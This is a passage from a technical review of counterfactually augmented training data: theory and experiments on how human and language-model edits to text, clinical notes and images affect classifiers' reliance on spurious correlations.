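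*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) illustrates this with a picture description in which a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The statement that the two children are eating something follows from the description. An editor makes the statement false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, so a simple classifier trained on this pair learns to use the verb and ignore the number. It will wrongly accept the statement that three children are eating something.

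Their linear model makes the argument exact. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and it determines the average values of the core features x<sub>r</sub> and the spurious features x<sub>s</sub>:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I).$$

The only difference between them is that μ<sub>s</sub> can change after training. The squared length of μ<sub>r</sub> or μ<sub>s</sub> measures how much those features reveal about the label, and Joshi and He set both to 1. With unlimited data, least-squares regression then gives

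$$\hat w = \big[\tfrac13\mu_r,\ \tfrac13\mu_s\big], \qquad\text{whereas the robust solution is}\qquad w_{\text{inv}} = \big[\tfrac12\mu_r,\ 0\big].$$

A complete edit shifts the core features by −2yμ<sub>r</sub>, from one class's average to the other's, and leaves x<sub>s</sub> unchanged. In the combined data, x<sub>s</sub> then no longer predicts the label, as with "horror" in the film reviews, and is no longer correlated with the core features. Regression therefore gives x<sub>s</sub> no weight and recovers w<sub>inv</sub>.

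Suppose the editor changes only some of the core features, x<sub>r1</sub>, and leaves the others, x<sub>r2</sub>, unchanged. The edited copy of a positive example then has a negative label but keeps values of x<sub>r2</sub> typical of positive examples. In the combined data, x<sub>r2</sub> is uncorrelated with the label, just like x<sub>s</sub>, so regression gives it no weight either.

### How much of the signal must the edits reach?

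Let a = ‖μ<sub>r1</sub>‖² be the share of the core features' squared signal that the edits reach. Joshi and He measure a model's error as the mean squared difference between its output and the robust solution's, on test data in which the spurious features are independent of the label. They show in Proposition 1 that incomplete edits lead to a larger error than no edits if a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

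This figure is too high because of a slip in the proof. It treats edited and unedited core features as uncorrelated, although both follow the label. With the missing term restored, the errors are

$$\ell(\hat w) = \frac16, \qquad \ell(\hat w_{\text{inc}}) = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)},$$

where ŵ<sub>inc</sub> comes from incomplete edits. The threshold is then exactly one half. At a = 0.6, for example, the edits reduce the error from 0.167 to 0.125, whereas the published threshold implies that they increase it. Their qualitative conclusion still holds, since edits that reach under half of the signal do more harm than good on this test.

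If the spurious features reverse their relation to the label, the model trained on originals has an error of 7/18, or 0.39, while the error of the model trained on edits stays the same.

| Training data | Error if spurious features are independent of the label | Error if their relation to the label reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Edits reaching 25% of the core signal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
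| Edits reaching 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Edits reaching 75% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Edits reaching 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the spurious correlation reverses, edits are worthwhile once they cover an eighth of the signal. Incomplete label-flipping edits therefore still protect against changes in spurious attributes, but they don't achieve the lowest possible worst-case risk because the model has less evidence. A developer who tests only under mild shifts may see this reduce performance without seeing the protection that the edits provide under a reversal.

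Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the neglect of unedited core features "myopia". They use a different linear method and measure how closely the direction of a classifier's weights matches that of the robust one. If s is the squared signal of the spurious features relative to that of all core features, their formulas imply that edits bring the classifier closer to the robust one when

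$$a > \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

Edits again need to reach half of the core signal when the core and spurious features are equally strong, but only a fifth of it when the spurious features are four times as strong.

Fan and colleagues use this analysis to explain why edits help more with sentiment than with inference. Few features of a film review determine its verdict, so editors change most of them. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a verb, a number, a place, a negation or many other details, and each edit changes only one or two. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured a or s for either task.

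### Testing one type of edit against another

Joshi and He tested the idea on the inference pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. They used linguistic rules to sort the edits into six types. Lexical edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, resemantic edits replace short phrases, and the other four types change a negation, change a quantity, insert words or delete them. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on each type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 unedited pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

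| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Resemantic | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits or insertions improved accuracy on test edits of the same type by more than four points. Lexical edits reduced accuracy on all five other types, as the linear model predicts for edits that change too little. Insertions reduced it on four, with the largest drop on negation, where accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 69.3% after training on unedited pairs. The negation test has only 80 examples, and the gap shrank to nine points when the researchers repeated the experiment with different samples of training data. Resemantic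 edits generalized better to other types, probably because replacing a phrase can change many kinds of detail.

The harm also depended on how many originals were in the training set. With 7,000 examples, 10% of them edits, models trained on insertions and models trained on unedited pairs both reached 77.3% accuracy on negation. Unedited core features still predicted the label in the originals.

Results were better for question answering. The researchers replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions in BoolQ with edits of one type. Lexical edits improved accuracy by 12 points on lexical test questions and by 2 to 12 points on the other four types. Negation edits slightly reduced accuracy on lexical and resemantic questions.

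### Variety, data size and pretraining

If coverage is the problem, more varied edits should help even without more data. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types increased.

Adding more edits of the usual kinds helped much less. Training with edits gave higher accuracy on MNLI than training on the same number of original examples, but only below about 2,000 examples. Above that, the originals gave higher accuracy, which is consistent with the null result of Huang and colleagues. New originals keep adding new core features, while crowdworkers tend to repeat the same kinds of edit.

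Pretraining can also reduce the benefit of edits, because edits that hide some core features do more harm to a model that already recognises many of them. On MNLI, BERT was 60.2% accurate after training with edits and 59.7% after training on the same number of originals. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, was 70.0% accurate with edits and 73.8% without. Fan and colleagues, however, report that edits generally outperformed the same number of originals even for natural language inference, except with a Bi-LSTM. The disagreement suggests the result depends on training details as well as on coverage.

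### When editing creates a new spurious attribute

In the linear model, complete edits leave x<sub>s</sub> unchanged, but human editors can strengthen a spurious attribute's correlation with the label. Huang and colleagues suspected that this had happened with negation words. Joshi and He counted the labels of hypotheses containing these words and found that the edits had increased the share of contradictions. The edits had also increased the share of entailments among hypotheses that mostly repeat words from the premise.

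Models trained with edits did worse than models trained on the same number of originals when the negation cue was misleading. On the test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, models trained with edits were 49.6% accurate, compared with 57.5% for models trained on originals. On ordinary MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, their accuracies were 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively.

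This kind of harm is worse for robustness than leaving a core feature unedited. Ignoring a core feature lowers a model's accuracy without making it more sensitive to spurious attributes, whereas relying more on the word "not" increases that sensitivity and can raise the model's worst-case risk above that of a model trained without edits.

### Recovering the neglected features

Training with edited reviews can make a model worse at classifying sentences with a complex structure. Fan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on film reviews with and without edits. One test sentence begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The model trained without edits gave it a 99% probability of being favourable, while the one trained with edits classified it as unfavourable. Editors mostly change individual words, and the researchers suggest that this led the model to rely on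 "predictable" without accounting for the "but" that follows.

Their proposed remedy relies on originals and edits having complementary faults. Originals lead a model to use all the core features but also the spurious ones, while edits lead it to ignore the spurious features but also some core ones. In their linear analysis, a weighted average of the two resulting classifiers points closer to the robust direction than either alone. If core and spurious features are equally strong and the edits change half of the core signal, each classifier has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the robust one, and the best average has 0.82. But this average puts some weight back on the spurious features, so it can still do badly when their relation to the label reverses.

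In practice, Fan and colleagues don't average classifiers but add two terms to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha \sum_{e} \big\lVert \nabla_{\omega}\, R_e(\omega \cdot M)\big|_{\omega = 1} \big\rVert^2 + \beta\, \big\lVert h_{\perp} - h'_{\perp} \big\rVert^2.$$

The first added term treats originals and edits as two separate sources, e, each with its own average loss R<sub>e</sub>. It penalises the model M if rescaling its outputs would reduce the loss on either source. The second term penalises any difference between each original and its edit in the part of their internal representations that doesn't affect the predicted label, h<sub>⊥</sub> and h′<sub>⊥</sub>, on the assumption that this part mostly holds spurious features.

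The first term has a theoretical weakness. An unedited core feature predicts the right label in the originals and the wrong one in the edited copies, just as a spurious feature does. A strict requirement that features predict the label correctly in both the originals and the edited copies would therefore exclude the core feature along with the spurious one.

The method still improved accuracy on new sources. With human edits, it raised average sentiment accuracy from 88.4% to 90.1% for BERT and from 91.6% to 93.0% for RoBERTa. For inference, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 72.7%. These gains are hard to separate from chance variation. In *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023), a shorter paper from the same year, BERT trained with the same edits but without the extra terms reached 89.0%, which reduces the gain on sentiment from 1.7 points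 to 1.1.

### Contexts that the editor doesn't consider

An editor can know the right attribute and still miss some of its effects. In the earlier product review example, a cheerful review could come from a sincere reviewer who likes the product or, less often, from a sarcastic one who dislikes it. Mouli and colleagues use the term *context-guessing machine* for an editor, human or program, that considers only the most likely explanation.

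Suppose an editor writes a negative version of a cheerful review but not a neutral one. Training on the pair teaches a classifier to treat cheerful and negative reviews alike, but does not teach it to treat neutral reviews the same way. The classifier may therefore misclassify reviews if sarcastic reviewers start to like more products.

The training data can close this gap if they include neutral reviews and the editor recognises these as praise from sarcastic reviewers. Reversing the sentiment then produces a cheerful review, which links the neutral tone to the other two tones. But more data doesn't always help. Mouli and colleagues prove this with a different example, which can also be read in terms of reviews.

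Suppose a review's tone X is the reviewer's sentiment, C = ±1, plus twice their temperament, U. Of the reviewers, 40% are gloomy (U = −1), 40% are effusive (U = 1), and 20% are even-tempered (U = 0). Half of each group like the product.

| Tone of the review | Possible authors (share of all reviews) | Likeliest guess | Tone after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Effusive, likes it (20%) | Effusive, likes it | 1 |
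| 1 | Effusive, dislikes it (20%), or even-tempered, likes it (10%) | Effusive, dislikes it | 3 |
| −1 | Gloomy, likes it (20%), or even-tempered, dislikes it (10%) | Gloomy, likes it | −3 |
| −3 | Gloomy, dislikes it (20%) | Gloomy, dislikes it | −1 |

The edits link tone 1 with tone 3, and −1 with −3. A classifier that gives one answer for both positive tones and another for both negative tones is therefore consistent on every edited pair. But when an even-tempered reviewer changes their mind, the tone moves between 1 and −1 and the classifier's answer changes, so it is sensitive to sentiment for 20% of reviewers. More reviews won't help, since the editor makes the same guess each time. In this example, only a classifier that always gives the same answer is fully invariant.

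The general theorem is that edits from such a guess never impose more invariance than true counterfactuals and sometimes impose less. They never impose more because settling on one explanation can rule out possible versions of a text but can't add new ones. The example shows that they sometimes impose less.

Instead of guessing, an editor can draw the explanation at random according to its probability, or write a version for every likely explanation. With random draws, the editor would treat about 100 of every 1,000 cheerful reviews as sarcastic and write neutral versions of them. Someone hiring annotators could ask for one edit that assumes the reviewer is sincere and another that assumes they are sarcastic. Mouli and colleagues don't test this, and it works only for contexts that someone has thought of.

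### How could anyone know that coverage is complete?

A developer needs a complete list of the spurious attributes for label-preserving edits, or of the core features for label-flipping ones. The training data alone aren't enough to produce either list. In Joshi and He's linear model, swapping the names of the core and spurious features doesn't change the distribution of the data, so no analysis of those data can show which is which. That knowledge has to come from people, other data or a model trained on other data.

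Some methods use the mistakes of a partly trained model to identify spurious attributes. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that this tends to reveal one attribute at a time. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 83% of cases and the second object in 61%. After the second pass, the background figure had fallen to 71% and the second-object figure had risen above 70%. Two such methods reduced reliance on either the background or the second object, depending on when in training the mistakes were collected, but increased reliance on the other.

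*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) describes a method that instead looks for recurring visual concepts without annotations. It raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 28.4% to 80.0%, but that dataset has only two planted attributes, both visible objects or scenes.

Recent methods use language models to suggest possible spurious attributes, then use edits to check them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model read unlabelled training examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that detects the pattern. They keep the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then edits each pattern out of some examples without changing the right answer, and they measure whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

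For MNLI, this procedure selected ten patterns, including overlapping words and negation. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, was strongly associated with a label, but neither model relied on it. So correlation in the data does not reliably show which edits a particular model needs.

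People have annotated CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, for mentions of eight identities, which allows a rough estimate of what such a search misses. The search found six of the eight without using the annotations but missed "male" and "female". Balancing the data by the patterns it found and retraining BERT's last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier work achieved with human annotations.

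A search can improve the score without finding the right attributes, though. A simpler search over single words returned ten insults and none of the eight identities, yet it raised average worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, with large differences between runs. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that their method can't find attributes that a short program can't detect, such as topic or style. Most data sets have no list of known attributes, so nobody can count the ones a search missed.

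For reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, a fixed list of attributes is still common. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five, including length and bold text, and its limitations section leaves open whether the method works for others. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use no fixed list in *RewardExplainer*. They train a language model to explain why one answer received a higher score than another, then test each explanation by adding the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for explanations from GPT-4o.

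These tests show that a model uses a feature, but not that the feature is spurious. He and colleagues need a further step to pick out behaviours that seem unrelated to the quality of an answer. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which searches models that link images and text for associations that nobody specified in advance, has the same limitation. One model was more likely to retrieve pictures of smiling people for the word "person". Of the 15 associations that the researchers could check on a second set of photographs, 14 had the same direction. Whether an association is a fault depends on the task.

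Each search also applies only to the model tested. After the developer edits the attributes found in the search and retrains, the new model may rely on other spurious attributes, as the classifiers did on UrbanCars. The developer therefore has to repeat the search after each round of edits. Even if a search finds nothing more, the model may still rely on attributes that the method missed.

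## Can language models write the edits?

Language models can write useful edits. Training on their edits has often raised accuracy on text from new sources about as much as training on human edits. Their main weakness is that the edited text may not match its new label. Early generators often failed to reverse the verdict in a text, so the classifier trained on mislabeled examples. Most of the methods in this section make label-flipping edits and differ in how much of the text they may change. CATO, a method for clinical notes and reviews, instead keeps the label and changes a specified attribute.

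### Swapping words for their antonyms

The simplest method needs only a list of words that express a verdict and a dictionary of antonyms. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) use a linear classifier to help build the list. They take the words with the largest weights and look for pairs of texts that have opposite labels but are almost identical after one such word is removed from each. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" form such a pair, which suggests that "amazing" and "boring" determine the label. For film reviews, the search selected 32 words, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them express a verdict. A program then replaces these words with antonyms and reverses the label.

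With these edits, the linear classifier's accuracy on human-revised film reviews rose from 61.5% to 74.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 81.6% to 74.2%. When people supplied a list of 282 verdict words instead, its accuracy on revised reviews reached 85.7%, close to the 86.9% it reached with 1,707 human-written revisions.

The gain did not carry over to new sources. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences from film reviews, with and without 2,203 antonym edits. Adding the edits changed accuracy from 77.9% to 77.6% on tweets, from 94.7% to 94.2% on Yelp and from 90.4% to 91.0% on Amazon. Swapping in an antonym also doesn't always reverse a review's sentiment. One favourable review begins "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast" and ends with the reviewer eager to buy the game for another console. The program changed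 "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" and labelled the result unfavourable, although the change had made the review more favourable.

### Filling gaps in a sentence

Polyjuice, a generator from 2021, can make a wider range of changes. Its developers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on existing collections of edited texts (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). Users can choose among eight types of edit: negation, quantifier, lexical, resemantic, insert, delete, restructure and shuffle (*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, 2023). They can also leave a gap where they want the change, a feature that *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used to target words for sensitive attributes.

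None of these controls determines the label. According to the developers' figures, which Sen and colleagues cite, 40% to 63% of the edits leave the label unchanged, depending on the task. Someone therefore has to label the output before a classifier can train on it.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, make the label an input to the generator. They first train a classifier on the original data and measure how strongly its score responds to each word. They remove the most influential words and have T5, another language model, fill the gaps to suit a new label. If z stands for the removed words, x̃ for the text with gaps and y for the original label, the generator's training loss is

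$$-\sum_t \log P(z_t \mid z_{<t}, \tilde{x}, y)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{\hat{y}\neq y}\sum_t \log\big(1-P(z_t \mid z_{<t}, \tilde{x}, \hat{y})\big).$$

The first term rewards T5 for restoring the original words under the original label. The second penalises it for producing them under any other label, which stops it from ignoring the label. Adding the second term raised the share of edits that flipped the label from 42% to 69%. Finally, the classifier discards edits that it doesn't assign to the intended label.

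This design is circular because the classifier that selects the words and checks the result learned from the biased data. If it relies on "horror", it may select that word for replacement, T5 may fill in "romance", and the classifier may accept the result as a favourable review even though the reviewer's opinion hasn't changed. Training on that example would strengthen the spurious correlation. Wen and colleagues reduce the risk by editing only examples that the classifier gets right. For natural language inference, the words the classifier selected overlapped only partly with those that people had marked as reasons for the label (F1 score of 0.46).

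Their sentiment results also show why the choice of test matters. The table gives the accuracy of a large RoBERTa model trained on short film reviews. One comparison method replaces random words with BERT's suggestions and keeps the label.

| Training data | Yelp reviews | Human-edited film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 94.8 | 88.9 |
| With random words replaced | 96.2 | 88.3 |
| With AutoCAD edits | 95.6 | 94.5 |

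On Yelp, random replacements worked slightly better than counterfactual edits, while only the counterfactual edits helped on human-edited reviews.

### Borrowing phrases from other texts

A generator that keeps making the same few changes can introduce new spurious correlations, as crowdworkers did with negation. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) therefore supplies the language model with phrases from real texts. It trains a search model on Kaushik and colleagues' human revisions to take a sentence from a review and find sentences with the opposite verdict in a collection of about eight million. GPT-3 then receives the original review, keywords from the retrieved sentences, four worked examples and the instructions Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowdworkers.

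For natural language inference, GPT-3 alone changed "My taxes are $135" to "My taxes are not $135", but with retrieved words it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". In about 9,500 edits, GPT-3 used a negation 1,400 times on its own and 691 times with retrieval.

The difference appeared on HANS, which tests one specific spurious attribute, word overlap. In HANS, the second sentence reuses words from the first but often doesn't follow from it. A classifier trained without edits was 68.2% accurate. Training on edits by GPT-3 alone reduced accuracy to 64.4%, while training on edits made with retrieval raised it to 72.6%. Retrieval helped only with a search model suited to the task, and accuracy fell to 60.5% with an ordinary keyword search.

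Dixit and colleagues checked 100 edits for each task and found wrong labels on 41% of the film reviews and 40% of the inference pairs. Accuracy on new sources still rose, probably because there were too few wrong labels to do much harm. They edited about 7% of the film reviews, so fewer than 3% of the labels in the combined data were wrong. But with so few edits, a word like "horror" stays almost as predictive as before, so balancing the data explains little of the gain. New vocabulary alone doesn't explain the gain, since adding the same number of ordinary Amazon film reviews reduced accuracy on tweets from 75.3% to 69.7%.

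### Rewriting most of the sentence

Howard and colleagues drop the requirement that an edit change as little as possible. They extract the things a review mentions, such as "film" or "plot devices", but not the words of praise or blame. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned only on reviews with the opposite verdict then writes a new sentence, using a decoding procedure that strongly favours sentences containing all of those things. In one variant, the new sentence starts with the original's first word, and in the other it starts with the original's longest opening that expresses no sentiment. For the Dreamcast review, the second variant ends with "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

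With 2,203 edits, this variant raised accuracy by 0.8 points on tweets and 1.5 on Amazon compared with training without edits, and made almost no difference on Yelp. All three results were better than with the same number of antonym edits. However, only about half of the edits in a sample of 50 that the researchers inspected had changed the sentiment.

Looser edits also weaken the argument for editing. A label-flipping edit balances an attribute by leaving it unchanged, but this procedure preserves only the listed things and the opening, so tone, length and everything else can change along with the label. Accuracy fell on nearly every test when the researchers removed the constraints altogether, which fits this concern. When they compared different rewrites of the same sentence, those closer to the original usually gave better results on tweets, Amazon reviews and edited reviews.

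### Prompting a large model and filtering its answers

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, let GPT-3 write far more edits than they need and discard the bad ones. For each inference pair, they split the premise into phrases, remove one at a time, and ask GPT-3 to fill the gap so that a new label applies. They can't know in advance which phrase determines the label, so they try them all. Simple rules remove answers that copy the prompt, repeat much of the hypothesis or use common negation words to flip the label. A second model, trained on inference, then scores each new premise P′ by how much it raises the probability of the intended label l′:

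$$\Delta = p(l' \mid P', H) - p(l' \mid P, H),$$

where P is the original premise and H the hypothesis.

Annotators who saw only the new pairs chose the intended label for 83.1% of GPT-3's edits and 82.6% of Kaushik and colleagues' human edits. GPT-3 did worse than people when the new label was "contradiction", but its edits were much more varied. Training on them made classifiers 10% more consistent between originals and edits but only 2% more accurate on data from other sources.

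A study from December 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, uses newer models and targets named phrases. Its author, Christopher Román Jaimes, scores each two-word phrase w for a label l by

$$\log\big(\text{count}(w,l)\big)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI hypotheses labelled "contradiction" and never with another label, which gives it a score of 8.3. "In the" is far more common but is only weakly associated with the label, and scores about 2.4. For hypotheses that contain the top phrases, GPT-5 mini edits the premise to make another label correct. For example, if the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", it moves the boys' trampoline indoors. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judge each edit, and the procedure keeps it only if both approve.

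Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact classifier, on SNLI and then fine-tuned it on 14,631 edits and their originals. It then labelled both versions correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but only to 88.4% when each pass through the data also included a fresh sample of ordinary examples.

This tests named attributes, because a classifier that reads only the hypothesis never gets both examples in a pair right. However, the 468 test pairs came from the same generator and judges as the training edits, so the classifier trained on those edits may have learned some patterns in how GPT-5 mini edits. The study includes no data from outside SNLI.

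### Human edits compared with model edits

Three of these studies also trained classifiers on Kaushik and colleagues' human edits. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Howard and colleagues' figures are for the variant that keeps the neutral opening, with 2,203 edits of each kind.

| Study and test data | No edits | Model edits | Human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues, tweets | 75.3 | 78.1 | 75.8 |
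| Same study, short film reviews | 84.6 | 90.8 | 88.2 |
| Same study, Yelp | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Same study, human-edited film reviews | 83.8 | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Howard and colleagues, tweets | 77.9 | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Same study, Yelp | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.5 |
| Same study, Amazon | 90.4 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Same study, human-edited film reviews | 92.1 | 94.8 | 96.1 |
| Wen and colleagues, MNLI, BERT | 63.0 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
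| Same study, MNLI, large RoBERTa | 80.1 | 82.3 | 81.9 |

On data from other sources, classifiers trained on model edits did at least as well as those trained on human edits in every row except Howard and colleagues' tweets. Training on human edits worked better for human-edited film reviews, which reflect the editors' habits. All rows except the edited reviews measure only accuracy on another dataset, so they don't show which spurious attributes the classifiers stopped using.

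Some of the comparisons give the models an advantage. Wen and colleagues generated an edit for each of 20,000 sentence pairs, but people had edited only a small part of that set. Dixit and colleagues included Yelp reviews in their search collection, so Yelp was not an entirely new source for their edits.

In their equal-size comparison, Sen and colleagues also tested edits that Polyjuice, ChatGPT and Flan-T5, a smaller open model, made to sexist and hateful posts. On new sources, ChatGPT's edits did almost as well as the human ones, while the other two generators' edits did poorly. For the post "I do not like female engineering teachers", ChatGPT wrote "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers." Polyjuice wrote "I do not like female managers teachers", which is garbled and still sexist.

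In this comparison, people had vetted the human edits and removed invalid ones, but the researchers gave every model edit the opposite label without checking it. To see which edits were useful, they measured how much each text helped a classifier predict its assigned label. Edits by Polyjuice and Flan-T5 scored low, probably because many had changed too little to flip the label. Polyjuice also returned nothing for 553 of 1,244 sexist posts. These failure rates come from generators released by 2023, so they may overstate the problem for current models.

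### Rewriting a note as another caregiver would have written it

A language model asked to rewrite a clinical note in another caregiver's style may also change the patient's diagnosis. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings, while a colleague rarely does. A model that imitates the first caregiver may treat the readings as part of their style and invent one for a patient who never had high blood pressure. CATO, a method from Feder, Wald and colleagues, uses other hospital records, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs, to separate a caregiver's style from the condition of their patients.

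The method assumes that among patients with the same records M, the choice of caregiver has nothing to do with what each caregiver would have written. Real notes by caregiver c then show what c would have written about similar patients:

$$P\big(X(c)\big) = \int P(X \mid C=c,\, M=m)\; dP(m).$$

The records provide evidence for the step Pearl calls abduction, which a language model would otherwise have to do by guessing from the text alone. The assumption fails if something the records omit, such as how ill a patient looks, affects which caregiver the patient gets.

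Few notes exist for any exact combination of caregiver and records, so CATO starts from an earlier note about the same patient and proceeds as follows:

1. Take a patient whose last progress note and discharge summary are by the same caregiver.
2. Find a second patient with similar medications and laboratory results, whose progress note is also by that caregiver but whose discharge summary is by caregiver c.
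3. Convert the notes into numerical representations and subtract the second patient's progress note from their discharge summary.
4. Add this difference to the first patient's progress note, and use the result as the summary that c would have written.

For patient i and matched patient j, the estimate is

$$\hat{x}_i(c) = x_{i,\text{pre}} + \big(x_j - x_{j,\text{pre}}\big),$$

where "pre" marks the progress note. Suppose one of the numbers measures how terse a note is. If the first patient's progress note scores 3, the second patient's scores 4 and their summary by c scores 9, the estimate is 3 + 5 = 8. Using the second patient's summary directly would give 9 and would carry over any lasting difference between the two patients.

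Economists call this method *difference-in-differences* and use it to estimate the effects of policies. It assumes that both patients' notes would have changed by the same amount under caregiver c. If the second patient's health got worse in hospital, the difference includes that decline as well as the change in style. Matching on the diagnosis and the records reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

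CATO can also produce text by having a language model rewrite a note in the style of caregiver c after seeing c's notes on similar patients. The rewrite can leave out clinical facts, as a sample by GPT-4 shows. The original note, which is invented, describes a 58-year-old man with pneumonia, a history of hypertension and an abnormal chest X-ray. GPT-4's shorter version keeps the pneumonia but omits the hypertension and the X-ray result. If the task were to detect hypertension, this edit would have removed the core feature and kept the label.

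Feder, Wald and colleagues suggest checking for such errors by testing whether the rewritten notes differ statistically from real notes by caregiver c about patients with similar records.

In their main clinical experiments, the researchers used the shifted numerical representations rather than rewritten text. They trained a classifier to find medical conditions in notes from a Boston hospital and tested it on notes from other hospitals. CATO raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 over ordinary training, averaged over five runs. Reweighting and several methods that encourage invariance helped less. Unmatched edits by a language model helped least, although they were the only method to improve results on notes from the original hospital. CATO also did best at dividing notes into sections.

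These experiments test on another dataset rather than intervening on the caregiver. Hospitals differ in their patients, procedures and record-keeping as well as their writers, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from ignoring style.

### Why unmatched rewriting hurt

The restaurant experiment mentioned earlier does test a named attribute, using rewritten text. Reviewers rated the food, service, noise, ambience and the restaurant overall, and annotators recorded which of these each text discussed. The experiment introduced a correlation of 0.72 between mentioning food and the overall rating, and a linear classifier's task was to predict whether that rating was high or low.

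| Training data | Edits | Accuracy without the planted correlation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Originals, reweighted | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive edits | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Edits matched on ratings | 926 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO | 2,537 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

For the naive edits, GPT-4 rewrote each review in the style of another chosen at random. A negative review rewritten in the style of a positive one may pick up some of its praise, and then the original label no longer fits. Two results support this explanation. Naive edits reduced accuracy even without the planted correlation, so they must have damaged something besides the link between food and rating. The damage disappeared when the researchers paired reviews with the same ratings. Random pairing also does not ensure that the two reviews differ in whether they mention food, so many rewrites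 would leave the spurious attribute unchanged.

CATO pairs reviews that have the same food and overall ratings but differ in whether the text mentions food. This works because the ratings are available even when the text doesn't mention food. If a reviewer rated the food highly but wrote only about the service, GPT-4 can add praise for the food that fits what the reviewer thought.

CATO's advantage over edits matched only on ratings is less certain than it looks in the table, because CATO supplied more than twice as many edits. The test set also had at most 755 reviews, so each accuracy has a standard error of at least 1.3 points.

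## Does editing images help under real shifts?

Editing images has raised accuracy on data from new cameras, hospitals and microphones, most clearly when someone knew which differences between the sources were irrelevant. The evidence for edits made by generative models is weaker. Most of it comes from *planted* shifts, where researchers create a spurious correlation in the training data and remove or reverse it in the test data. In a *natural* shift, the test data come from a different source, and nobody knows everything that changed.

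### Rotations and colour changes

Some edits, such as rotating a picture or changing its colours at random, need no generative model. By the condition of Ilse, Tomczak and Forré described earlier, rotation simulates an intervention when the sources differ only in the object's angle, and changing the hue does so when they differ only in colour.

Ilse and colleagues tested both edits on handwritten digits with artificial shifts. In one experiment, each of four sources showed the digits at a different angle. They trained the classifier on three sources and tested it on the fourth. The selection procedure described earlier, which selects the edit that makes the sources hardest to tell apart, chose rotation every time. On upright digits, the hardest case, accuracy was 75.4% with ordinary training and 96.1% with random rotations.

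In the other experiment, the digits 0 to 4 formed one class and 5 to 9 the other. The researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a classifier that read every digit perfectly would be right 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of images from one training source, 90% from the other and only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 17.1% accuracy on the test images, while training with random changes to hue and position gave 74.1%, close to that 75% limit. As in the earlier example with two cues, the gain came with a loss of accuracy on the training sources, which fell from 87.4% to 72.1%.

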